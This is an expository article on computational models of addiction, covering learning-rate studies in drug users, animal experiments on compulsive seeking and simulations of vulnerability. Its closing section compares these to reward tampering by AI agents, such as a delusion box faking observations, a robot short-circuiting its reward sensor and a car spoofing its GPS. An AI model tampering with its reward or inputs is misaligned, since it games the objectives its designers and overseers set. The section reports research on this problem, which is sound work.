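| Choice and result | Fast and consistent (α = 0.5, β = 10) | Slow (α = 0.1, β = 10) | Noisy (α = 0.5, β = 2) |
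|---|---|---|---|
| A, win | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, win | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B, loss | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| A, loss | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| A, win | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| A, win | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| All six choices | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.033 |

The switch to B makes the first learner unlikely, but the other two fit almost equally well. The slow learner has learned only a small difference between the machines, while the noisy learner has learned a large difference but responds to it weakly. More data can separate them. After 20 straight wins on A, the slow learner would choose A 99% of the time and the noisy learner 73%. If the better machine keeps changing, the learned values have less time to settle and the two learners are harder to tell apart.

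One person's choices leave a lot of uncertainty about that person's parameters, so researchers usually fit the model to a whole group at once. This hierarchical method assumes that each person's parameters come from a shared distribution, and so it pulls extreme estimates towards the group average.

Researchers also have to choose between models. In *Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* (2019), Kanen, Ersche and colleagues compared seven models of choices made by 18 people with stimulant use disorder, 19 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 19 healthy volunteers. They scored each model by its marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over all the parameter values the model allowed in advance. This averaging penalises extra parameters that do not improve the fit enough.

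The winning model had separate learning rates for positive and negative feedback. It also had a "reinforcement sensitivity", which has the same role as β, and two kinds of "stickiness", the tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its result. One kind applied to the picture chosen and the other to the side of the screen. Adding picture stickiness to the simplest model improved its log score by 297, while separating the two learning rates improved it by 149.

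Researchers simulate choices with known parameters and check that fitting recovers those parameters. They also check that the model reproduces what people did. In Kanen and colleagues' simulations, stimulant users made extra errors after the better picture changed, as the real users had, but only if picture stickiness was allowed to differ between groups. The simulated groups also differed in how they reacted to misleading feedback, although the real groups did not.

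A model can beat its rivals and still predict choices poorly. In Spry, James and colleagues (2026), *Effort and substance use*, 100 people chose between an easy and a hard button-pressing task for money. A temporal-difference model beat two models that weighed the effort against the reward on offer. But its score on choices left out of the fitting works out to a typical probability of about 53% for the option each person actually chose. Assuming that everyone picks the easy task two-thirds of the time, the study average, would predict the choices about as well.

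### Do users learn too little from losses?

Slow learning from bad outcomes could help explain why people continue using a drug despite the harm. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, Smith and colleagues found that 147 people with substance use disorders adjusted their expectations more slowly after losses than 54 controls did. Participants played 20 games, each with 16 choices among three options whose chances of winning stayed fixed. A year later, 83 of the users and 48 of the controls did the task again, and the difference was still there. This was not an independent replication, because the same people took part.

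The difference was also small. Among participants who returned for follow-up, the average learning rate for losses was initially 0.39 in users and 0.43 in controls. At follow-up it was 0.35 in users and 0.39 in controls. The standard deviation was about 0.15.

*Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder* (Lim, Cardinal and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar difference between 44 men dependent on cocaine and 41 controls. The cocaine users learned more slowly from losing 50 pence, but their learning from winning 50 pence was not reliably different. By contrast, Kanen and colleagues found that stimulant users learned more from negative feedback and less from positive feedback than controls did, and were more likely to stick with the same picture.

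Differences between the models could explain part of this conflict. Smith's model has no stickiness, so someone who repeats a losing choice because they made it last time will look as if they barely learned from the loss. Kanen's model can attribute the repetition to stickiness, so its estimate of the learning rate can be higher. But Lim and colleagues' model also included stickiness, and they still found slower learning from losses.

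The task is a more likely explanation, because Lim and colleagues found slower learning from punishment again in a second sample that seems to be largely the people Kanen studied. That sample and Kanen's each had ten people dependent on cocaine, eight dependent on amphetamine, and controls with an average age of 32.7. In Kanen's task, the negative feedback was a frowning face, which also followed about 15% of correct choices, and the better picture changed repeatedly. In Lim's task, people lost money and the better picture stayed the same. Kanen's task mainly tests whether people notice a change, while Lim's mainly tests whether they can form a stable preference from unreliable results.

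The two models also define punishment differently. Kanen and colleagues count every unrewarded choice as punishment, while Lim and colleagues give losing money its own learning rate. Fitting one model to both tasks in the same people would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. Neither result yet supports a general claim about how stimulant users respond to bad outcomes.

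The effects of medication also differed between the two tasks. Participants in both experiments took amisulpride and pramipexole, which act on dopamine D2/3 receptors. In Lim's task both drugs improved users' learning from punishment, but in Kanen's task one of them reduced it. A drug that appears to correct a learning fault in one task may therefore not do so in another.

Cocaine and amphetamine reduce animals' learning from losses while the drugs are active, but this cannot easily explain Smith's result because the users in that study had been abstinent for about three months on average. Most were in treatment or a recovery programme.

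### Choice consistency and years of use

In *The relationship between regular substance use and cost comparisons* (2026), Ruiz, Paskewitz and Baskin-Sommers tested 137 adults from the New Haven area in Connecticut, 103 of whom had used at least one substance regularly. In each of 200 trials, participants chose between two cards that could lose them between $1 and $5. One card was consistently safer for half of the task, and the safer card changed every 25 trials for the other half.

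People with more years of regular use had a lower β, meaning that they chose the better card less consistently (p = 0.017). They did not differ reliably in how quickly they learned or how much the size of a loss affected them. They were less likely than others to repeat a choice that had just avoided a loss. They were no more likely to repeat one that had led to a loss, although the researchers had expected them to be. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that people who keep using a drug despite its harms may know about them but use that knowledge inconsistently.

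The measure of use adds up the years for each substance, so someone who smoked and drank regularly for the same ten years scores 20. It does not distinguish current from past use. The analysis adjusted for age, but the study cannot show whether drug use made people inconsistent or inconsistent people used drugs for longer.

A low β is also hard to interpret, because anything the model cannot predict can lower it. Someone might choose at random, care little about a few dollars or follow a strategy the model leaves out. Forgetting earlier results would also make choices look inconsistent, and the model in *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* estimates forgetting separately from decision noise. Brain recordings may help explain a low β. *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value*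 reports that the brains of people with opioid use disorder represented the value of risky choices largely normally, but less reliably. This would fit a problem with using values rather than calculating them.

People may choose more consistently as they recover. The users in Smith's study chose less consistently than controls at first, but the main analysis showed no lasting difference over the year. Among people who used stimulants or opioids, those whose symptoms fell more tended to become more consistent, although these correlations were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

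### Pavlovian bias in people quitting smoking

Pavlovian bias is the tendency to act when a cue signals a reward and hold back when it signals a punishment, even if the opposite response would be better. It might lead a smoker who is trying to quit to reach for a cigarette when they see one.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Pavlovian Bias in Smoking Cessation Success and Neurocognitive Alterations*, measured the bias in 86 young smokers before and after a clinic programme of about five weeks. Participants learned whether to press a button or wait after each of four pictures. Two pictures offered money, and two threatened an electric shock. The model gives pressing a total weight of

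W(press) = Q(press) + b + πV

Q(press) is the learned value of pressing, b is a general tendency to press, V is the value of the picture itself, and π is the strength of the Pavlovian bias. The weight of waiting is simply its learned value.

Suppose someone learns that waiting is worth 2 and pressing is worth 1, and that the picture is worth 1.8. With b = 0 and no Pavlovian bias, they would wrongly press 27% of the time. With π = 1, the weight of pressing rises to 2.8 and they would press 69% of the time, despite having learned the correct response. The smokers showed a bias of this kind. They responded correctly 80% of the time when they had to press for money, but only 66% when they had to wait for it.

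The bias did not predict on its own who would quit (p = 0.68), but clinic attendance predicted quitting less strongly in people with a higher bias (p = 0.031). A one-unit increase in attendance multiplied the fitted odds of quitting by about 3.1 at the reference level of bias, and by about 1.3 when the bias was one unit higher. Lee and colleagues treat attendance as a sign of motivation and conclude that the bias undermines people's efforts to quit. However, some people may have stopped attending because they had already started smoking again.

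Bias towards reward increased in smokers who quit but not in those who kept smoking. Lee and colleagues suggest that abstinence lowers dopamine and strengthens the bias, which could make relapse more likely. To test this, researchers would have to follow the quitters to see whether those whose bias increased most relapsed more often.

### Risk attitudes before opioid use

Konova, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Markers of Risky Decision-making for Identification of Temporal Windows of Vulnerability*, followed 70 people in treatment for opioid use disorder for up to seven months. At each of 552 sessions, patients chose repeatedly between a certain $5 and a lottery. Sometimes they knew the chance of winning, and sometimes the researchers hid part of this information. The standard model for such choices is

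EU = (p − λA/2) × v^θ

EU is the expected utility of the lottery, v is the prize, p is the chance of winning, and A is the share of information about the odds that is hidden. θ measures tolerance of known risk, and λ measures dislike of unknown odds (ambiguity).

For someone with θ = 0.6, the certain $5 has a utility of about 2.6 and a known 50% chance of $20 has a utility of 3.0, so they prefer the lottery. If 74% of the information is hidden and λ = 0.6, the lottery's utility falls to 1.7 and they prefer the $5. If λ then drops to 0.1, the lottery's utility rises to 2.8 and they choose it, although their attitude to known risk has not changed.

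After 252 of the 552 sessions, patients used opioids before the next session. They were more likely to do so when they had been more tolerant of ambiguity than usual (odds ratio 1.37, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.76). An odds ratio of 1.37 would raise a 46% chance of use to about 54%. The association remained after Konova and colleagues adjusted for clinical factors such as craving, withdrawal and missed medication. Tolerance of known risk did not predict use.

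Compared with 55 controls, patients showed the opposite pattern: they were more tolerant of known risk but not of ambiguity. A parameter that distinguishes patients from other people may therefore be of little use for predicting when a patient is in danger, and vice versa.

An increase of eight percentage points is too small for a clinician to rely on alone. The odds ratio also describes the patients used to estimate it, so a clinic would need to test the forecast on new patients. The researchers counted missed urine tests as positive, so some of the recorded drug use may have been just missed appointments.

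### Can the parameters predict outcomes?

Other attempts at prediction have been less successful. In Smith's study, no parameter predicted symptoms a year later across all users. Among stimulant users, those who learned faster from losses at the start had worse symptoms later (r = 0.40 after adjustment), although users as a group had learned more slowly than controls. This correlation was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. Smith and colleagues speculate that slow learning from bad experiences might help people persist through the unpleasant parts of recovery. A treatment that made patients learn faster from losses might not help them.

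Fröhner, Waltmann and colleagues (2025), in *Relevance of Probabilistic Reversal Learning for Adolescent Drinking Trajectories*, tested 143 adolescents at ages 14, 16 and 18. Neither learning rates nor sensitivity to wins and losses was related to drinking. Only 7% of participants drank at hazardous levels by 18, so the study had little chance of showing whether these parameters predict addiction.

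Spry and colleagues used fitted parameters to assign 84% of participants to the correct group, including all 29 people who used both opioids and tobacco, but they did not test this classification on new people. Their hierarchical model had already pulled each person's estimates towards the average of that person's group, which makes the groups easier to separate. The groups' choices between the easy and hard tasks did not differ significantly. The opioid users also came from a separate study, and the groups differed in age, education and race.

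Prediction also requires parameters that stay reasonably stable. Researchers measure this with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when differences between people stay exactly the same and 0 when none of them last. In Smith's study, the correlation over a year was 0.43 for learning from losses, 0.32 for choice consistency and 0.15 for the total number of wins. Some of this instability may reflect real change.

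If the variation between test sessions were all measurement error, a true correlation of 0.5 between learning from losses and a perfectly measured outcome would appear as about 0.33. A study would then need about 70 people, instead of about 29, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging repeated tests can make the measurements more reliable. In Konova's study, the two risk parameters had average correlations of about 0.6 between pairs of sessions in controls, but averaging five sessions gave reliabilities of almost 0.9.

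Many studies would be too small even if their measures were reliable. Harlé, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Altered Statistical Learning and Decision-Making in Methamphetamine Dependence*, compared 16 users with 16 controls. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, roughly four times the difference in learning from losses among Smith's returning participants. Small studies that find significant differences therefore tend to overestimate them.

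The parameters are not specific to addiction either. In Kanen's study, stimulant users and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder both learned more from negative feedback than controls did, although stimulant users were stickier than controls and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were less sticky. More than half of the substance users in Smith's study had major depression, and almost two-thirds had more than one substance use disorder. Comparing such a group with healthy people cannot show which condition caused a difference.

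### The gap between the tasks and the theories

None of these tasks offered a drug as the reward, so they cannot test some of the main theories of addiction. In Redish's model, the fault affects learning only when a drug causes a surge of dopamine, so an addicted agent could learn normally about coloured circles and small sums of money. The setpoint for cocaine in Keramati's model would also have no direct effect on choices between two ways of winning points.

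Dezfouli and colleagues' model predicts a change in the value of ordinary rewards, but a standard choice task might not reveal it. If one machine is worth 0.7 and another 0.3, and drug use has raised the basal reward level by 0.2, the learned values fall to 0.5 and 0.1. The difference is still 0.4, so the softmax rule gives the same choice probabilities. Detecting the change would require a task in which people could also decide whether to play, or how long to wait for a reward.

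In Kanen's model, stickiness depends only on the previous choice, so low stickiness does not rule out a drug habit. Good planning in the two-step task does not rule one out either.

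## Why only a minority become compulsive users

People with addictions differ only modestly from other people on most fitted parameters, but people who try the same drug can go on to have very different lives. This is hard to explain with a model in which every dose adds to the drug's value. Redish's 2004 agent, with a reward of 1, a dopamine surge (D) of 0.025 and a learning rate of 0.1, values the drug above 2 after about 440 doses. If it then accepts a punishment of 2 to get the drug, an agent with half the dopamine surge will do the same after about 840 doses. In this model, a weaker surge delays compulsive use but does not prevent it, so everyone who keeps taking the drug should end up compulsive.

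In Dezfouli and colleagues' version, which caps the drug's value, agents can have different outcomes, but only if they differed to begin with.

### How many users become dependent

Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a large US survey to estimate how many people become dependent after first using a drug. Drug Policy Facts quotes their figures.

| Drug | Dependent within ten years | Dependent at some point in life |
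|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% |

Unlike users of most other drugs, most nicotine users become dependent, though it usually takes them more than ten years. A model of accumulating doses predicts roughly this pattern, since smokers take many doses a day for decades. Estimates also depend on the diagnosis. An Australian survey, *Conditional probabilities of substance use disorders and associated risk factors* (2018), counted any substance use disorder and put the lifetime share of users who develop one at 34% for cannabis and up to 50% for stimulants.

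Many people try a drug a few times and stop, so surveys cannot show whether differences in exposure explain why only some users become compulsive. In experiments on animals, researchers can give every animal the same access to the drug.

### Rats with the same exposure to cocaine

*Animal Models of Compulsive Eating Behavior* describes three tests for rats that Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues based on parts of the human diagnosis of addiction in 2004. They measured whether a rat kept seeking cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, how hard it would work for a single infusion, and whether it continued when the drug came with punishment. Addiction-like behaviour appeared only after prolonged use.

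A later experiment, *[18F]-Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, applied the tests to 43 rats. Eight met all three criteria and 15 met none. The researchers compared those eight with eight of the 15. Both groups had taken about the same total amount of cocaine, so exposure did not explain the difference.

The proportion of rats classed as addicted, 19%, depends on the cutoff the researchers chose, so it is not a natural rate of addiction in rats, even though it looks similar to the human figure for cocaine. A rat met a criterion if it scored above the 60th percentile, so by definition about 40% of rats met each one. If the three scores were unrelated, about three of the 43 rats would be expected to meet all three criteria. Eight did, which suggests that the three behaviours have a common cause.

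Belin and colleagues (2008) looked for a trait that could identify vulnerable rats before they had taken any drug. They used a task in which a rat must wait for a brief light before poking its nose into a hole. Rats that often responded too early, a sign of impulsivity, were more likely to keep taking cocaine later despite foot shocks. Rats that were unusually active in a new place started taking cocaine more readily, but were not more likely to become compulsive. According to *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, impulsive rats also escalated their intake much more than others, although they had not learned to take the drug any faster. A model with one parameter for vulnerability would struggle to explain these results, because different traits predicted how readily rats started taking cocaine and whether they became compulsive.

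Impulsivity alone may not be enough to cause compulsive use. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* followed male rats from before their first dose and found a higher risk of compulsive cocaine seeking in those that were both impulsive and "sticky", or prone to repeat their last choice. If compulsion requires both traits, that would help explain why it is uncommon. For example, if each trait occurred in 40% of rats and the two were unrelated, only 16% would have both.

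Murray, Dilleen and colleagues (2014), in *Increased Impulsivity Retards the Transition to Dorsolateral Striatal Dopamine Control*, found that the dorsolateral striatum, which supports habits, took control of cocaine seeking more slowly in impulsive rats. Habit theorists might expect the opposite, with impulsive rats becoming compulsive because they form drug habits faster.

### Mice with the same dopamine signal

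The same dose of cocaine may release more dopamine in one animal than in another. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) removed much of this variation by leaving out the drug. They gave mice a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons and let them press a lever to turn on a laser, which made the neurons fire in bursts. The mice could earn up to 80 stimulations a day for 12 days. In four later sessions, every third stimulation came with a mild foot shock. Other mice worked for cocaine or sucrose under a similar schedule.

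| Reward | Mice tested | Persisted (cut intake by less than 20%) | Stopped (cut intake by more than 80%) | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Sucrose | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

Dopamine stimulation produced compulsive behaviour in most of the mice without any drug. This is good evidence for the part of Redish's theory that attributes addiction to a dopamine surge. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that cocaine had a weaker effect because it acts more slowly, or because it also raises serotonin, which may oppose some effects of dopamine.

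The ten mice that stopped are a bigger problem for dopamine-only models than the cocaine users that stopped, because these mice had received the same kind of signal as the mice that persisted. All the mice had earned the maximum number of stimulations in training, and they were genetically very similar. The two groups had also worked about equally hard as each stimulation required more lever presses, and were equally sensitive to pain in a separate test. If R, D and the number of doses are the same, Redish's equation gives every mouse the same value for the lever, so they should all persist or all stop.

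The equation could still split the mice into two groups from small differences in the dopamine signal, if the value of stimulation was close to the cost of the shock. Under the softmax rule with β = 10, a mouse would press 95% of the time if the value exceeded the cost by 0.3, and 5% of the time if it fell short by 0.3. But when the same laboratory tested 109 mice in 2018, persistence was unrelated to the proportion of cells in the stimulated area that carried the light-sensitive protein (r = 0.075 in the 71 mice examined). This proportion is an indirect measure of dopamine release, but there was no sign in it that persistent mice received a stronger signal.

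Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, however, were more excitable in the mice that persisted. When Pascoli and colleagues suppressed this region in another 16 mice, only five persisted, compared with 14 of the same mice without suppression. The suppressed sessions always came first, so extra experience could have contributed to the increase, but five of 16 is also significantly fewer than the 23 of 34 that persisted in the original experiment. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers strengthened the connections from this region to the dorsal striatum in mice that had stopped, and the mice began pressing compulsively. Weakening the connections in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

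These experiments identify a circuit but do not explain why it changed in only some mice. According to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), the researchers suggested that each animal's life experiences might have altered how its genes worked. In the 2015 experiment, mice that would later persist pressed the lever more often in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it, when pressing achieved nothing. This difference appeared only towards the end of training, so Pascoli and colleagues think vulnerability may partly develop during use.

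Later experiments found the same division. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) report in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* that mice also split into two groups when taking cocaine risked a shock. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* found the same split with dopamine stimulation, and again the two groups had been willing to work about equally hard for it.

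Dopamine may still explain part of why some users become compulsive and others don't. In a 2026 study, *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, mice that preferred a brief stimulation or a low dose of cocaine to a natural reward were more likely to persist under punishment later. Their dopamine response to the reward cues forecast this preference. When mice kept choosing stimulation despite punishment, the difference between their dopamine responses to the two kinds of cue stayed stable, which suggests they were not updating the cues' values. Individuals might therefore differ in how they learn from a dopamine signal, even if the signal starts out the same.

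### Fewer dopamine receptors

Piray and colleagues built a model of this kind in 2010, using an actor-critic design. The "critic" learns values and calculates the prediction error, δ, and the "actor" uses δ to strengthen or weaken responses. In their model, people with fewer available dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens have a critic that learns more slowly from good outcomes than from bad ones, but an actor that learns normally.

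In a simplified example with a single response, taking a drug has a total outcome of +8 half the time and −12 the other half, for an average of −2. If the critic learns from both outcomes at a rate of 0.1, its value for the drug settles around −2. The good and bad surprises then cancel on average, so the actor does not strengthen the response.

If the critic's learning rate for good outcomes is only 0.05, its value estimate settles around −5.3, where the slow learning from good surprises balances the faster learning from bad ones. This estimate is too low, so a good outcome produces an error of about 13.3 and a bad one an error of about −6.7, for an average of +3.3. On average, then, each dose leads the actor to strengthen drug taking a little, even though the dose does more harm than good.

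This imbalance produces a lasting positive error without a special drug term, and only in vulnerable individuals. But nothing in the example is specific to drugs, whereas none of Pascoli's mice persisted for sucrose. Piray and colleagues add the assumption that drug use worsens the imbalance, so compulsion depends on both vulnerability and exposure. There is independent support for a role of receptors. *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* reports that variation in dopamine receptors is associated with differences in how individuals first respond to drugs and drug cues. That does not establish that receptors affect the critic's learning rate as the model requires.

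### Different responses to cues

Rats also differ in how they respond when a lever signals that food is coming. Some, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and nibble it, although this has no effect on the food. Others, called goal-trackers, go straight to the food dish. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* describes sign-tracking as a possible model of vulnerability to addiction, because sign-trackers may be slower to stop responding when the food stops coming or loses its value, though researchers dispute this.

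*Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014) explains the two types with a planner and a model-free system that learns a separate value for each object. For example, the planner might assign a value of 1 to going to the dish and 0.8 to going to the lever, because the lever is a detour. The model-free system might assign 1 to the lever but only 0.5 to the dish, because the dish is also there between trials, when no food arrives.

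| Weight of the model-free system | Net value of the lever | Net value of the dish | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.95 | Goal-tracking |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Sign-tracking |

Sign-trackers and goal-trackers have both learned that the lever predicts food, and they differ only in the weight. Huys and colleagues applied similar reasoning to addiction in 2014. Dopamine shows the classic prediction-error pattern in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers, so a drug that boosts this signal should affect sign-trackers more.

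The evidence that sign-tracking leads to addiction is weak. *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior* found no relation between tracking style and addiction-like behaviour in rats that were given 45 sessions of cocaine and assessed on the three criteria from 2004. Sign-tracking could still influence early drug seeking or the response to drug cues. The model also assumes that each rat has a fixed weight, but *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats* found that a rat's style with one lever did not predict its style with another lever that signalled a different reward.

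### Identical agents with different luck

Explanations based on receptors and cue responses rely on differences that existed from the start to account for different outcomes. In *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019) simulated identical agents whose outcomes still diverged. Each agent combined a model-free learner with a planner that could make only a limited number of calculations per step. The agents moved through 22 states, with a healthy reward of 1 at one end and an addictive reward of 10 at the other. The addictive reward led into a maze of 14 states with unpredictable penalties, and on average these penalties made it the worse choice.

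The agents first spent 50 steps without the addictive reward, then 1,000 steps with it. Almost all came to strongly prefer one reward. Those that came to prefer the addictive one usually did so within 100 steps. Ognibene and colleagues attribute the split to the random choices agents make before they have learned much. An agent that happens to find the large reward early keeps returning to it and explores the alternatives less, so it has a poor model of how to do better.

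Agents with more planning capacity were much less likely to become addicted, and their addiction rate fell with experience, while that of poor planners rose. With 50 calculations per step, about half the agents were addicted after 1,000 steps, and up to 90% after 10,000. With 500 calculations, up to 20% were addicted at first and none by the end. Purely model-free agents eventually learned to avoid the addictive reward, but most took 100,000 steps or more. Agents that had longer to learn about the healthy reward before meeting the addictive one were less likely to become addicted, though a sudden change in the healthy reward's location could still start an addiction.

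A simpler simulation shows how feedback can amplify luck. An agent chooses between a drug with a strength of 1 and another activity with a strength of 2, with probabilities proportional to their strengths. Each choice adds 1 to the chosen option's strength, perhaps because the agent gets better at it or makes friends through it. The agent has a one in three chance of choosing the drug first. If it does, the strengths become equal and its chance of choosing the drug next rises to one in two.

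| Times the agent takes the drug in its first three choices | Proportion of agents | Chance of taking the drug more often than not in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3% |
| 1 | 30% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 81% |

A quarter of these agents end up taking the drug most of the time, although they all started with the same strengths and followed the same rule. Early choices matter most because the strengths are still small. After 100 choices, one more changes very little, so a preference that began by chance looks like a stable trait. If the other activity starts with a strength of 5, only 3% of agents end up taking the drug most of the time.

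Neither simulation reproduces Pascoli's result. Pascoli's mice had one rewarding lever, no complex consequences to navigate and no competing activity, and all of them reached the maximum number of stimulations. Ognibene and colleagues also call an agent addicted if it visits the addictive reward more often than the healthy one, which is a looser standard than continuing despite punishment. Their model suits gambling better, where no drug acts on the brain and the harms are spread over many parts of a person's life.

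Researchers could test the role of luck by randomly assigning animals to have more early success with either a drug or an alternative, then equalising their total exposure. If early chance matters, the group with more early success on the drug should contain more compulsive animals, even if both groups had the same traits at the start.

### Different faults in different people

In 2008 Redish, Jensen and Johnson proposed that addiction has no single cause. They listed ten points at which a normal decision-making system can fail, which cover most of the accounts modellers have developed separately. These include a shifted setpoint, overvaluation of the drug in the planning or habit system, a poor balance between those two systems, a failure to recognise situations correctly, and overly steep discounting. A drug may act on several of these points, and people may differ in where they are vulnerable.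 Someone with no serious weakness at any point the drug affects could use it for years without becoming compulsive.

This fits the evidence that the traits that predict starting cocaine use differ from those that predict compulsive use. It is also consistent with steep discounting being a weak risk factor overall, since it would matter a great deal for some people and not at all for others. Even the claim that learning cannot cancel the drug signal could hold for a few individuals, as Jaffe and colleagues suggested for rats that respond strongly to nicotine.

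With ten possible faults to choose from, researchers could explain any patient after the fact. To make the proposal testable, they would have to identify a person's fault before observing the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They could then predict when that person will relapse. Relapse should be most likely as the drug wears off for someone with a raised setpoint, on returning to an old neighbourhood for someone who misjudges situations, and when the drug is within reach for someone who discounts the future steeply.

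Treatment offers another test. Suppose a therapy corrects a fault that a quarter of patients have, raising their chance of abstinence from 30% to 70% without helping anyone else. In a trial of all patients, abstinence would rise only from 30% to 40%, and researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they enrolled only patients with the fault, they would need just over 20 in each group. If selection were less accurate and only half of those enrolled had the fault, they would need about 90.

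A successful trial in patients selected for having the fault would not confirm the theory, because the therapy might help everyone. Researchers would also need to test it in patients without the fault, and ideally compare it with a second therapy aimed at a different fault. Redish, Jensen and Johnson's proposal predicts that each therapy will work better in the patients whose fault it targets. Current tests may not be reliable enough to sort patients this way, since a person's fitted parameters can change a good deal from one session to the next.

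## Addiction models and reward tampering by artificial agents

The failure points that Redish, Jensen and Johnson listed apply to decision-making systems in general, so a computer program could in principle fail in the same ways. Computer scientists have studied one such failure, called reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces or delivers its reward instead of doing the task its designers intended. Anthropic, an AI company, compares this to a person hacking their employer's payroll system to add a zero to their salary. An older name for it, wireheading, comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains.

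### Three formal descriptions of tampering

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Because the reward is part of those observations, the agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens in the environment.

The agent cannot be sure at first that such a box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ its average reward per step without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. When r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is about 67%. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard noted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are not complete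 proofs.

Ring and Orseau expected two other agents to use the box. One pursues a goal defined by its observations, which the box can fake. The other tries to predict its observations, which the box can make perfectly predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

Rewards can also be wrong without deliberate tampering. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it full reward. (This is Tom Everitt, a computer scientist, not the Everitt of habit theory.) They add one function to the usual states, actions and rewards:

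observed reward = C(s, true reward)

The corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged in most states s, but in the shower it turns a true reward of 0 into an observed reward of 1. The agent sees only the observed reward.

The paper proves that no agent can reliably do well without further assumptions. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so the agent observes the same things in both. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it cannot rule out that the cake reward is the false one. It needs information about the shower from a source other than the reward it gets there, much as a person can learn about heroin from people who do not take it.

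Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. Arrows lead from the agent's actions to their effects and finally to its rewards. When a robot tidies a room, the path runs from the action through the state of the room to the reward. If another path runs from the action through the reward function, the agent may gain by changing that function, though the path doesn't prove that it would. Without such a path, the agent has nothing to gain by changing the function.

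An agent can also tamper with the information its reward function receives. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination. The 2019 paper counts wireheaded rats and pleasurable drugs as real cases of tampering with a reward function, and virtual reality as one of tampering with its input.

### What each addiction model corrupts

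The addiction models place the fault in different components, so treating every drug as a change to the reward function is too simple. The table gives the equivalent faults in artificial agents.

| Addiction model | Corrupted component | Equivalent fault in an artificial agent | Do the three descriptions cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redish's 2004 model | Update signal | Prediction errors can never fall below a positive amount | No |
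| Dayan's version, without the maximum operator | Reward sensor | The sensor reports more reward than the agent earned | Yes |
| Keramati's cocaine model | Internal setpoint | The agent's actions change a setting in its reward function | Yes |
| Zhang's κ model | Gain on learned value | A multiplier inflates some values at the moment of choice | No |
| Steep discounting | Discount factor | γ is too low for the task | No |
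| Latent causes | State inference | The agent mistakes a new situation for an old one | Partly |
| Habit theory | Choice of controller | Stored responses override a working planner | No |

Dayan's version belongs with the reward sensor because adding D to every prediction error, with no lower limit, is mathematically the same as adding D to the reward. The setpoint is a looser match, because cocaine use changes what is rewarding for a rat but the rat gains nothing from the change. An agent that could choose its own setpoint would presumably pick one that is easy to reach, whereas cocaine moves the rat's setpoint further away.

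The latent-cause model of addiction only partly matches the delusion box. The delusion box gives the agent false observations, whereas a person in the latent-cause model can observe the world accurately and still misjudge which situation they are in.

### A false reward and a faulty update

The first two rows of the table look similar but have very different long-run effects. Suppose that tampering makes a reward of 1 look like 10, that the agent's learning rate is 0.1, and that nothing of value follows the reward. The next table compares this agent with one that has Redish's fault and receives an ordinary reward of 1 with a dopamine surge of 0.025.

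| Rewards received | False reward: value | False reward: next error | Faulty update: value | Faulty update: next error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.51 | 3.49 | 0.67 | 0.357 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 1.16 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 3.41 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 25.91 | 0.025 |

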